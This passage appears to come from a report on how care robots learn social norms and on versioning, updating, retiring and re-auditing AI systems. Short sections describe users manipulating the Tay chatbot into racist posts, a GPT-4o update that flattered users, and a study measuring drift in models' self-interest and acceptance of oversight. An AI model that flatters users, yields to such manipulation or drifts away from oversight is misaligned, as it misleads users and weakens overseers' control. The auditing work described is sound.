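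The researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up the space, such as opening with a sonnet. The models kept copying the habits, whereas young children in earlier experiments copied pointless actions less when copying put them at a disadvantage. With Gemma 4 31B as the helper, both the newcomer's accuracy and its rule-following fell by more than half.

NormGym gives some reason to think that stronger models are better at telling a rule from a shared habit. Li and colleagues took the eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and made all the other agents share an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight. But this was an easy version of the problem, because the model had already mastered those rules and a red X marked every breach as it happened, which is a clearer sign of disapproval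 than residents usually give.

### Reading a rebuke in a group chat

People often show disapproval by joking, and *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested whether language models notice. The study put a model into a simulated group chat with three or four characters, also played by language models, who followed a hidden norm and rebuked the newcomer for breaking it. In one chat, friends responded to bad exam results with dark humour and found sympathy out of place. Each of the six models tested took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

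After a rebuke, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down within three turns 84.3% of the time, while Mistral Medium 3.1 had the lowest rate, at 57.6%. Models backed down after a direct complaint in 80.4% of cases, but after mockery in only 61.4%. These rates overstate how much the models learned, because an apology counted as backing down even if the model later repeated the mistake. A better sign of learning is whether a model went on to make fewer mistakes when it had seen more examples of the norm before its first one. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed this effect to a modest extent, and the four open models showed no clear sign of it.

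The models complied with the group's norm 99.3% of the time when it was informal address and 64.3% of the time when it was formal address, and every model showed the same gap. They had learned a casual manner in training, and the cues in the chat often failed to override it. A robot left to discover for itself that residents want to be called by their surnames would have to overcome the same casual default.

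When a system learns also matters. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, gave small models an external memory and tested them in simulated encounters based on norms from five countries. A judge scored each encounter from −1 for breaking a norm to +1 for following it. The best model averaged 0.13 without memory, 0.25 when it updated its notes after every turn of conversation, and 0.34 when it reflected once at the end of each encounter. Frequent updates probably pick up too much noise, so a deployed system might do better to update its notes between interactions than during them.

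The notes also helped in situations the models hadn't met before. In a small test with 15 reversed norms, such as showing children the respect normally due to elders, notes raised the average score from −0.42 to −0.03. This was a large improvement, but the model still broke norms about as often as it followed them.

Learning from people's reactions costs little per robot and can begin to work after a few encounters. A robot that runs its own model can learn this way without a network connection, though models small enough to run on a robot have learned less well than larger ones. Each robot also ends up with social behavior that no one at the manufacturer has seen.

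### When a few people teach the robot

A system that learns from people's reactions is shaped most by those who react most. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of launch, after a group of users got it to post racist messages. Jacniacki and Bilski see the same risk in better norm learning, since a model that is good at fitting in with groups will also fit in with toxic ones.

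A few nursing home residents can dominate the feedback a robot receives without anyone planning it. Suppose that 36 of 40 residents like being called by their first names and four don't, and that the robot greets each of them by first name 50 times a month. The residents who like it express approval once in 50 greetings, which makes 36 approving remarks. The other four object half the time, which makes 100 objections. Almost three-quarters of the reactions are then complaints, although they come from a tenth of the residents.

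Counting each person once would give the robot the right answer, 36 to four. But the robot would have to recognise people and remember who said what, which some residents won't want. The count would still miss anyone who is too ill or too shy to react. The four who object haven't changed the home's norm, so the robot should treat their objections as personal preferences. It can use their surnames without changing how it greets anyone else.

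A stronger safeguard is to keep any norm the robot learns inactive until someone has tested it. The robot would record a proposed norm, such as "residents prefer surnames", with the reactions that led to it, but would not change its behavior. The manager would then test the proposal on recorded scenes, ask the residents about it, and either activate or discard it.

Researchers have tried similar arrangements for other kinds of learning. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), game-playing agents adopt new written guidance only if it scores strictly higher than the old guidance on separate tasks. In *SynAct* (2026), an agent receives a learned rule only after it has tried without the rule and failed in a way that matches the rule. One faulty rule did no harm because no failure ever triggered it.

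Manners, however, have no score as games and programming tasks do, so someone has to ask people whether the new greeting is better. A care robot also can't always wait for a failure before it applies a rule, because the failure may be an insult to a resident. Testing first slows learning, but few norms in a nursing home change so fast that a week's delay matters. If a resident objects to something the robot is doing to her, it should stop at once, whatever it has recorded about everybody else.

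### Surnames by four routes

The table applies each route to the change from first names to surnames. The times are rough estimates.

| Route | What has to happen | Time until the robot changes | Most likely trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The maker trains an adapter on greetings with surnames and sends it to the robot | Weeks | First names survive in summaries, or some unrelated behaviour gets worse |
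| Specification | The maker rewrites its guidance on forms of address and trains its next model on it | Months or longer | Homes that prefer first names get surnames too |
| Run-time rule | The manager types one sentence and tries it out | Minutes | The sentence overlooks an exception |
| Reactions | Residents object until the robot proposes the norm and the manager approves it | Days or weeks | A few loud residents decide, or the robot misses polite hints |

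For this norm, the written rule is the best choice. The people at the home can put the norm into words, models usually follow such rules, and the home can add one without the maker's help. The manager should include any exceptions in the rule, such as a resident with dementia who answers only to her first name.

Residents' reactions can then help with cases the written rule doesn't cover. If Mr Berg smiles at "Lars" and frowns at "Mr Berg", the robot can propose an exception for him, and a member of staff can ask him about it. Fine-tuning becomes worthwhile if the robot keeps reverting to first names despite the rule, which is quite possible given the results on formal address. The maker should change its specification only if many homes make the same complaint, and even then it might do better to have its robots ask each new resident which name to use.

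The written rule has another advantage if the machine will outlast several language models. An adapter fits only the model it was trained for, so the maker would have to retrain it after each replacement, while the manager can give the next model the same rule on the day it arrives.

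## Keeping track of versions, delivering updates and ending support

Any new rule about surnames, new adapter or new note in the robot's memory creates a new version of the care robot. If nobody records these changes, an auditor investigating a complaint may test a robot that behaves differently from the one that caused it. The maker also needs these records to update thousands of robots safely, and the owner needs them when the maker stops sending updates.

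### What a version record has to hold

Suppose a woman complains in April 2031 that the robot told her brother, in its evening summary on 14 March, about a visitor their mother wanted to keep private. To find out why, an auditor has to put a robot into the state the original was in that day and replay the evening's events.

| Part of the record | What to keep | What it might explain |
|---|---|---|
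| Weights | The exact model file and any adapter | A later model may be more discreet |
| Maker's instructions and filters | The full text, with dates | The instructions may have told the robot to name every visitor |
| Run-time rules | The home's text, who changed it and when | The manager may have added a privacy rule on 15 March |
| Memory | What the robot had stored about the mother | It may never have saved her request |
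| Control software | Version numbers and settings, including how much replies vary | An update may have changed who receives summaries |
| Hardware | Sensors, and parts that technicians replaced | A worn microphone may have missed the request |
| Human help | Messages from remote staff | Somebody may have approved the summary |
| Reference norms | The date and make-up of the panel in the last audit | Nobody may have asked a panel about visitors' privacy since 2026 |

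Engineers can record a hash of each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so the auditor can check that a file is the right one. A lost file can't be recovered from its hash, so somebody has to keep the files as well.

The AI's memory is the hardest part to keep. Saving a full copy every night would build up years of residents' private conversations, and residents may ask the home to delete theirs. The home could keep encrypted copies for a few months, long enough to cover most complaints, and accept that nobody can reproduce exactly how the AI behaved on older evenings.

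Even with a complete record, the auditor can't reproduce the evening word for word, because the model's replies vary and nobody can recreate the noise in the room. The auditor therefore has to replay the evening many times. If the robot names the visitor in 60 of 100 runs, the summary was typical of its behavior. If it does so only once, the summary was a rare slip and may need a different fix.

### Why a model name is not enough

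In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of sensitive questions it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. Someone who had recorded only the name "GPT-4", and not the version, could not have explained these changes.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't, so a record of the weights alone can miss changes. In August and early September 2025, for example, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models made Claude's answers worse. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.

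The best-documented case in a physical machine involves Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, covers its "5th Generation ADS" (automated driving system). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

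The system's name stayed the same, and the feature that moved the cars was not new. Waymo used its records of the software on each vehicle to identify the 3,067 that had the fault.

Auditors can't explain every failure from software records either. In January 2026, after Waymo had corrected the software, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from US accident investigators. By then, Austin's school district had counted 24 violations and complained that they were continuing despite the update, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). The January case doesn't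 show that the correction failed, because a person gave the car the wrong answer, but an auditor without a record of that answer could easily have blamed the software.

### Updating a whole fleet

Waymo has published more about its updates than most makers of robots. It puts safety-relevant updates through the same analysis it used for its first driverless service, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria for approving a release, including predicted collisions, compliance with road rules and "impeded progress", which covers stopping or slowing in ways that hold up traffic. Waymo's engineers compare the new release's predicted collision rate with those of earlier releases and a human benchmark.

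Approval also determines how the release is deployed. Managers can send it to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage and give some cities a smaller share of that mileage, while staff watch for behaviour the tests didn't predict. If something goes wrong, they can suspend some or all of the service. This is the company's own account, which doesn't give the scores a release must reach.

The maker of a care robot could similarly run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and ask a panel to judge the replies without knowing which version produced them. It might then install the new version in 50 robots for a week, which would produce 5,000 greetings if each robot greeted people 100 times that week.

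Suppose none of the 5,000 greetings in the first stage goes wrong. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate after n independent trials without a failure could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. A fleet of 10,000 robots makes a million greetings a week, so as many as 600 a week could still go wrong. A small first stage catches common faults but can miss rare ones, so the maker has to keep watching after the full release.

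The school-bus fault got through this way. Waymo deployed the August release broadly in mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October Waymo decided not to wait for its next regular release, and it sent out a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. The repair took eight weeks from the first known case, with no collisions but 12 citations. For almost two weeks the fleet ran two versions at once, so an auditor could not have told from the date and the system's name alone which software a particular car had.

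Waymo issued a corrected version, but a maker can instead restore the previous one, which is called a rollback. OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, three days after an update on 25 April 2025 made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI, quantitative tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A maker of care robots should take such impressions seriously, because testers can notice bad manners that are hard to measure.

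Rolling back a robot's software is more complicated if the robot has a memory. During two weeks with the new software, for example, a resident might ask the robot not to touch her shoulder. Restoring the old memory along with the old software would erase her request, but keeping the newer memory might preserve mistakes the faulty version wrote there. The robot should therefore label each note with the software version that wrote it, so that staff can keep her request and check the other notes.

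Waymo did not have to notify any owners of its recall, because it owns all the cars. A care robot has an owner to notify, as well as residents who will notice the change. A notice that lists only "improvements and bug fixes" doesn't explain to them what will be different. A useful notice would arrive before the update, describe the change (for example, that from Monday the robot will knock before it comes in) and explain how to object. A change in manners can nearly always wait until residents have had this notice, though an urgent security patch sometimes can't.

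### Driving manners that changed after release

Waymo's cars used to be unusually polite, always letting the other driver go at a four-way stop, the reporter Katherine Bindley recalled in WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). By June 2025, outsiders had noticed a change. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described cars starting to roll forward at a crossing when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as impatient human drivers do.

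Waymo made the change deliberately. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo could not have expanded in busy San Francisco without the change. The cars also learned to cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, which breaks a road rule in order to obey the rule against obstructing traffic.

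People in the city disagreed about the result. A regular passenger who had avoided taking Waymos downtown now found them as good as an Uber. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, liked the cars better when they followed the law strictly. He was startled when one began to accelerate as soon as he passed in front of it, and guessed that somebody had changed the programming.

Bindley's article is good evidence that Waymo retuned the cars and why, but weaker evidence of how they now drive, because most of the examples are single incidents and Ludwick wouldn't discuss specific cases of rule-breaking. Waymo told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, so assertive driving need not be dangerous. The recall report doesn't connect the school-bus fault with the retuning, although both involved how far a car should go to avoid holding other people up.

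Waymo's cars had been more deferential than local drivers from the start, and the company moved them closer to an existing norm. Nothing suggests that San Franciscans had recently become pushier. But drivers and pedestrians don't share a single norm about who should wait, and the update favoured the people in cars. Several of Waymo's twelve criteria concern pedestrian safety or delays to other vehicles, but none involves asking pedestrians whether they find the driving acceptable.

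### Fixed snapshots

An operator can avoid such surprises by choosing a snapshot, a version of a model that its developer promises not to change. A snapshot's name usually includes a date. OpenAI has offered software developers both "gpt-4o", a name it could redirect to newer versions, and "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which always referred to the same version.

A snapshot gives the home time to test and makes complaints easier to investigate, but the norms it learned get older. If each snapshot's newest training text is one year old when the home adopts it, that text will be three years old just before replacement if the home replaces snapshots every two years, and seven years old if it replaces them every six.

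A seven-year lag would hardly matter for most manners, but opinion on contested questions can change a lot in that time. The home can keep the weights fixed and edit the run-time rules whenever people's expectations change. Replacing the snapshot more often would reduce the lag in everything the rules don't cover, but each replacement would require another round of testing, and residents with dementia would have to get used to the new model's way of speaking.

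A snapshot that runs on its developer's servers becomes unavailable to customers when the developer retires it. Anthropic promises its customers at least 60 days' notice, which is very short for a home that expects to use its robot for 12 years. A robot that carries its own copy of an open model can keep using it for as long as the hardware works, though there may be nobody left to fix the model's faults.

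### When a model is retired

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026 and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so that could have been several hundred thousand people.

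Most of those who protested wanted the old manner of speaking, much as Mrs Hansen wants her "good morning", rather than newer norms. For these users, a retirement is an update they can't refuse, and the new model's better score on a politeness test won't console them.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses about future models, without promising to act on them. Its reasons include some users' attachment to older models and the value of those models for research.

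Stored weights could help an auditor long after a model has left public use. With the 2026 weights and a good version record, Anthropic could rerun the inputs behind an old complaint in 2034. Storing the weights doesn't keep a robot that relies on the model talking, because someone still has to run the model.

### Robots that outlive their makers' attention

A robot can lose its support suddenly. In December 2024, Embodied, the American maker of an $800 children's robot called Moxie, announced that it was closing. Moxie relied on the company's servers for conversation, so families had to prepare their children for it to stop talking. Embodied later released software that let owners with some technical skill run a replacement server at home.

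People may keep a robot for much longer than its makers expect. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) revisited families in the Toronto area whose children were three to six years old when they took part in a 2021 study of Luka, a tabletop robot that reads picture books aloud. Zhao and McEwen interviewed 19 of the 20 families in 2025, when the children were seven to ten and had outgrown the books. Eighteen families still had the robot, and the other had given it to a cousin's child.

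Use of the robot fell sharply after the first year and was low by the third and fourth, although most families still switched it on occasionally or kept it charged, and some played music on it. Twelve families described an emotional bond with the robot, and 11 valued it as a reminder of the child's early years. When one family let the battery run flat, their nine-year-old cried that they had killed it. A parent in another family didn't think the robot was alive but felt that throwing it out would be wrong, like throwing away a gift.

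The sample is small, and the families had bought the robot themselves and agreed to be studied. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true share of families who keep a Luka could be as low as 74%. The follow-up had no automatic logs, so its estimates of use rely on what families remembered. Still, the study gives makers a reason not to assume that a robot has left the home because its use has fallen. For example, a robot last updated in 2021 may still be there and greet a ten-year-old as if she were four.

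People can also stay attached to a product after its maker stops supporting it. Zhao and McEwen mention that some owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO held funerals for their dogs after Sony ended support.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from 11 December 2027, will require makers of products with digital elements to fix security weaknesses throughout a stated support period. The period must reflect how long buyers can reasonably expect to use the product, and it must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. A robot built to last 12 years should therefore get more than five years of support. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later. Makers must show buyers the month and year when support ends.

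These duties concern security, so a maker could patch its robot until 2038 without updating the manners it had in 2026. The Act also leaves out cars and medical devices, which have their own rules, and its support period doesn't cover a robot sold in 2026 unless somebody substantially modifies it later. The nursing home therefore needs a contract that also covers norms. It could require the maker to let staff edit the run-time rules after support ends, and to deposit the software with a third party who would release it if the company closed. The deposit should include the digital keys that the robot uses to check updates, because without them it may reject any repair that its maker didn't sign.

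### Foreign-made robots in the United States

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to authorise most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it treats as a security risk. The FCC can't authorise new models of these devices unless the Department of War approves them. The listing doesn't affect robots people have already bought, and shops can keep selling models the FCC authorised earlier (FCC, 2026).

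Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred makers of listed equipment from using the ordinary procedure for changing an authorised device. For robots, this would have blocked even security patches for machines already in people's homes. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day as the listing, lifts the bar for software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". These include every update that keeps a device working, such as security patches and changes that keep it compatible with other operating systems. The waiver lasts until at least 1 January 2029.

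| What somebody wants to do with a foreign-made model authorised before 28 July 2026 | Position |
|---|---|
| Keep using it, or buy another | Allowed |
| Install a security patch or an update that keeps it working | Allowed until at least 1 January 2029 |
| Install an update that changes only its manners | Unclear |
| Change its hardware | Needs a separate waiver |

The waiver doesn't mention manners. A maker could argue that a robot that insults people harms consumers, but that argument is weak for a change from first names to surnames. Moving the language model to a data centre may not avoid the question, because the definition of a listed robot includes model weights whether they run on board or remotely, according to *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. Having a manager type the change into the run-time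 rules looks safer because the maker isn't releasing anything, but the FCC hasn't ruled on that either.

Cooley (2026), another law firm, explains that the definition covers only machines that move on the ground at a distance from their operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), and have sensors, a network connection and control software. It excludes connected cars, fixed robots and medical devices. A robot vacuum can therefore be on the list, while a care robot that steadies residents might be excluded as a medical device.

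Hardware may become the tighter limit for a machine that has to last 12 years, because suppliers stop making parts. In October 2026 the FCC allowed hardware changes to an already authorised robot for the first time, while the agency's permanent rules for such products were still pending, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. A robot bought in early 2026 will be less than three years old when the software waiver could first expire. The FCC has extended similar waivers for drones and routers once, so it may well extend this one, but an American nursing home can't count on that when it signs a contract that runs to 2038.

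## Auditing a system again when the norms have moved

Suppose the care robot scored 92% in its 2026 audit, and in 2031 its maker offers a new version that scores 93%. The manager can't conclude from the similar scores that very little has changed. The reference norms may also have changed, as may the judge (the person or AI model that compares the robot's responses with those norms), and the effects of all these changes can cancel out.

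### Two versions and two sets of norms

An auditor can separate the effect of a new model version from the effect of new norms by scoring both versions against both sets of norms. In the invented example below, the old and new versions of a robot's model respond to the same 400 recorded scenes, such as a daughter arriving while her mother is getting dressed. One panel decides in 2026 what the robot may do in each scene, and a new panel does the same in 2031. A single judge then marks every response against each panel's answers.

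| | 2026 norms | 2031 norms |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 92% (368 scenes) | 84% (336 scenes) |
| New version | 90% (360 scenes) | 93% (372 scenes) |

The old version's responses are identical in both columns, so its score fell 8 points because people now object to conduct they accepted in 2026. The new version scores 9 points higher than the old one on the 2031 norms, which is what the home would gain by installing it, but 2 points lower on the 2026 norms. An update that made the robot more competent in general should have raised both scores, so most of the gain probably comes from a better fit with current expectations.

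Comparing 92% with 93% mixes the effect of the new version with the effect of the new norms, so the manager can't separate the two. The manager should decide mainly by the 2031 column. The 2026 column still matters for the fixed floor of basic rights, where the right answers shouldn't have changed. If the new version fails a scene about humiliating a resident that the old one passed, the maker needs to fix that fault, even if the overall score is high.

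Because both versions face the same scenes, the auditor can compare them scene by scene. Only the scenes where the result changes affect the difference:

difference = (gained − lost) ÷ n

standard error = √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Here n is 400, "gained" counts scenes that pass only after the change, and "lost" counts scenes that pass only before it. If the new version gains 48 scenes on the 2031 norms and loses 12, the difference is 36 ÷ 400, or 9 percentage points, and the standard error is √(60 − 3.24) ÷ 400, or 1.9 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the difference.

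| Comparison | Gained | Lost | Difference in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 2026 norms to 2031 norms | 8 | 40 | −8 (−11.3 to −4.7) |
| 2026 norms, old version to new | 12 | 20 | −2 (−4.8 to +0.8) |
| 2031 norms, old version to new | 48 | 12 | +9 (+5.3 to +12.7) |

The 2-point loss may therefore be due to chance, but the other two differences are too large for that. Pairing the results gives a margin of 3.7 points, compared with 4.4 if an auditor treated 84% and 93% as results from two unrelated sets of scenes.

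These ranges account for the choice of scenes but not the choice of people. To check how much the choice of people matters, the auditor can split the 2031 panel at random and score the old version against each half. If the two scores differ by 6 points, an 8-point fall since 2026 is much less convincing.

### How small a change an audit can detect

Some results will differ between runs even if nobody has changed the system. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, set out to measure this noise before anything else. Disposition drift is a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests.

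The instrument, published in October 2026, has 30 questions about self-interest (whether the model declines resources or influence its task doesn't require) and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. The instrument also includes 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. To test the instrument on drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. A separate AI model classified the replies.

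Every configuration answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. On self-interest, the typical gap was about 3 percentage points. Across 40 configurations, only two gaps were large enough to look like real drift, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the classifier, so adding questions would have helped more than improving the classifier's accuracy.

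Kaplan also calculates the smallest drift the instrument would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 points for Qwen on self-interest when the model reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for the noisier configurations. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. In the nursing home's audit, the same formula gives about 4 points for the comparison on 2026 norms, so a real 2-point loss would usually go unnoticed.

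Different wordings of one question tend to get similar answers, which made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large in Kaplan's data. If the home's 400 scenes consisted of 100 scenes, each worded four ways, the margin of error on the 9-point gain could grow from 3.7 points to about 6.4.

Kaplan's most surprising result is about reasoning, which an operator can turn off to make a model faster and cheaper. The table shows how much Qwen's share of acceptable self-interest answers changed relative to the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

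| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on (points) | Reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, an auditor who tested only with reasoning on would have passed a model that had changed a great deal. A care robot may well answer with little or no reasoning, because residents won't wait half a minute for a greeting. The auditor should test it at the reasoning setting the home uses, and again with reasoning off.

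An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's average score across seven kinds of conduct fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18. The home should therefore ask for separate scores on greetings, privacy and physical help.

The study covers two small models and deliberate fine-tuning, not the updates that companies release. Kaplan also chose questions whose right answers no reasonable reviewer would dispute, which makes the test good for comparing versions but excludes most questions on which norms change. An auditor checking a model's manners has to supply the second set of norms.

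Several studies have compared the values of successive releases. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026) tracked moral values across releases of 14 models. Kaplan objects that this study and similar ones don't report how small a change they could have detected. *Value Portrait* (2025) found a large change between two releases of Mistral Small, whose benevolence score rose from −0.22 to 0.92, but very little change across three versions of GPT-4o.

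In *The Moving Target* (2026), Fan, Li and colleagues tested four families of open models over three generations each, covering 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual decisions. The average change from one generation to the next was well above what their no-drift comparison predicted. They warn that developers often carry a trust score over to later models without saying when it was measured. An operator should therefore expect a new release to have somewhat different values. To tell whether those values are closer to what people now expect, the operator also needs human judgments from both dates.

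### Building and dating reference norms

Human judgments used to test a model can go out of date, just as the model can. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with Americans who had judged the same 116 moral vignettes in an earlier, nationally representative survey. Most of the models gave care and fairness more weight relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity than those Americans did. Part of that gap could come from changes in Americans' moral judgments since the survey, but measuring how much would require human judgments from more than one date.

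For the care robot, the panel should include residents, staff, visitors and some outsiders. Each person should give their own view and say what they think others at the home expect. The file should record the date, the exact questions, how the organisers recruited the panel and how many people gave each answer.

The scenes need as much thought as the people. Most of what a care robot does is mundane, and *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out that stereotyping in mundane interactions also does harm, although prominent audits of AI decisions examine consequential settings such as hiring and child protection.

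Counts show disagreement that a majority verdict hides. Suppose 36 of 40 people accepted first names in 2026 and 22 of 40 accept them in 2031. The majority verdict is the same, but the norm is much weaker. An auditor could score the robot on scenes where at least 80% of the panel agree and, for the rest, check whether it asks the person what they want.

Tzeng and Dignum warn that a concrete definition of a value may work today and be outdated later, so some items will need new labels. Each new label should be dated and added beside the old one, because overwriting the old label would destroy the 2026 column. The new label should be based on people's answers, never on a new version of the system failing the item.

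Chance alone will make some items look as if they have changed. A fall from 36 to 22 out of 40 is 35 percentage points, well outside the margin of error of about 18, but a fall from 36 to 32 is 10 points with a margin of about 15, so it could be chance. If the auditor tests 400 items at the usual 95% standard, around 20 will seem to have changed even if none has. A second panel should confirm a change before anyone relabels the item.

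Answers to some items, such as whether the robot may strike a resident, should hardly change. If the 2031 panel is noticeably more tolerant of that, the auditor should first suspect the panel's recruitment or the item's wording. The auditor should also correct plain mistakes, such as a scene that names the wrong visitor, in both years' files.

### When the judge is out of date

Judging two versions against two sets of norms, with 400 scenes and five runs of each scene, takes 8,000 judgments. An auditor will want an AI model to make most of them, but that model also reflects the norms of the time when it was trained. A model trained in 2026 might rate "Good morning, Mrs Berg" as cold, even though the 2031 panel prefers it.

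Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if the same judge rates both versions and the biases affect both equally. When norms have moved, the biases may affect one version more than the other. Suppose the new version greets people by surname in 60 of the scenes it should pass under the 2031 norms, and the judge wrongly fails 20 of them. Its score drops from 93% to 88%. The old version rarely uses surnames, so its score stays the same, and the measured gain shrinks from 9 points to 4.

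Telling the judge that it is now 2031 probably won't help much, since Daryani and colleagues found that naming the year barely changed models' answers. A better method is to give the judge the panel's verdict on each scene, so that it has to compare the response with that verdict instead of relying on its own judgment. People should still mark a random sample of the responses, including many from scenes where the two panels disagree.

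A model that agrees with people on old scenes may not agree with them on new ones. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, and the models' ratings became significantly less similar to people's, though the size of the change varied across models. It also matters which people a model is compared with. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, describes research showing that models tend to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others. Its lead author, Zewail, quoted by UMass Amherst, calls it "a cautionary tale" for researchers who generate cultural data with models. A home with many residents from outside the West has particular reason to check the judge against its own people.

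Replacing the judge changes the measurement, because successive releases can differ as much as the two versions of Mistral Small did. The auditor should therefore keep all the robot's responses and have both the old and new judges mark them, so that any difference between the two sets of marks comes from the judges.

### What should set off a re-audit

An operator can re-audit a system on a fixed date, after a change to the product, or when there is evidence that a norm has changed. Each of these audits requires a different part of the comparison.

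| Trigger | What it can miss | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| A date, such as every January | A norm that changes within a month | Both versions, or the only version, on old and new norms |
| A change to the product | Norms that move while the robot stays the same | Old and new versions on the latest norms, plus the floor of basic rights |
| Evidence that a norm has moved | Discomfort that nobody mentions | The robot's stored responses, judged by a new panel |

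The product trigger works only if the operator knows about the change. Kaplan reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A home whose robot relies on a remote model could rerun 50 fixed scenes every week to catch unannounced changes.

The way people use a system can provide evidence about norms. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes continuously monitoring deployed systems for aggregate patterns, which people then interpret, without tracking individual users. Its signals include sudden jumps in output and repeated use of similar text. A nursing home might instead count how often people cover the camera or tell the robot to go away. These counts can't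 explain why people did so, but they can prompt the home to ask.

A short survey is more direct, though it needs enough people. Suppose approval of the camera during visits falls from 70% to 50%. With 40 randomly chosen people in each survey, the margin of error on that change is about 21 points, so the fall could be chance. With 400 in each, the margin is under 7 points. One home can ask everybody who lives there, but a maker looking for a trend among its customers should pool answers from many homes.

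The cheapest sensible arrangement uses all three triggers. The home tests each update before installing it, asks a few questions about contested norms every six months, and runs the full comparison every two or three years in case the other checks missed something.

### New York City's yearly audits

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools on a fixed schedule since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using these tools to screen job candidates, or employees up for promotion, unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that the tool is being used. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

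The main statistic is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The formula is the same every year, so New York's experience is evidence about compulsory repeat audits, not about moving norms.

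Few employers published anything at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports up to early November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

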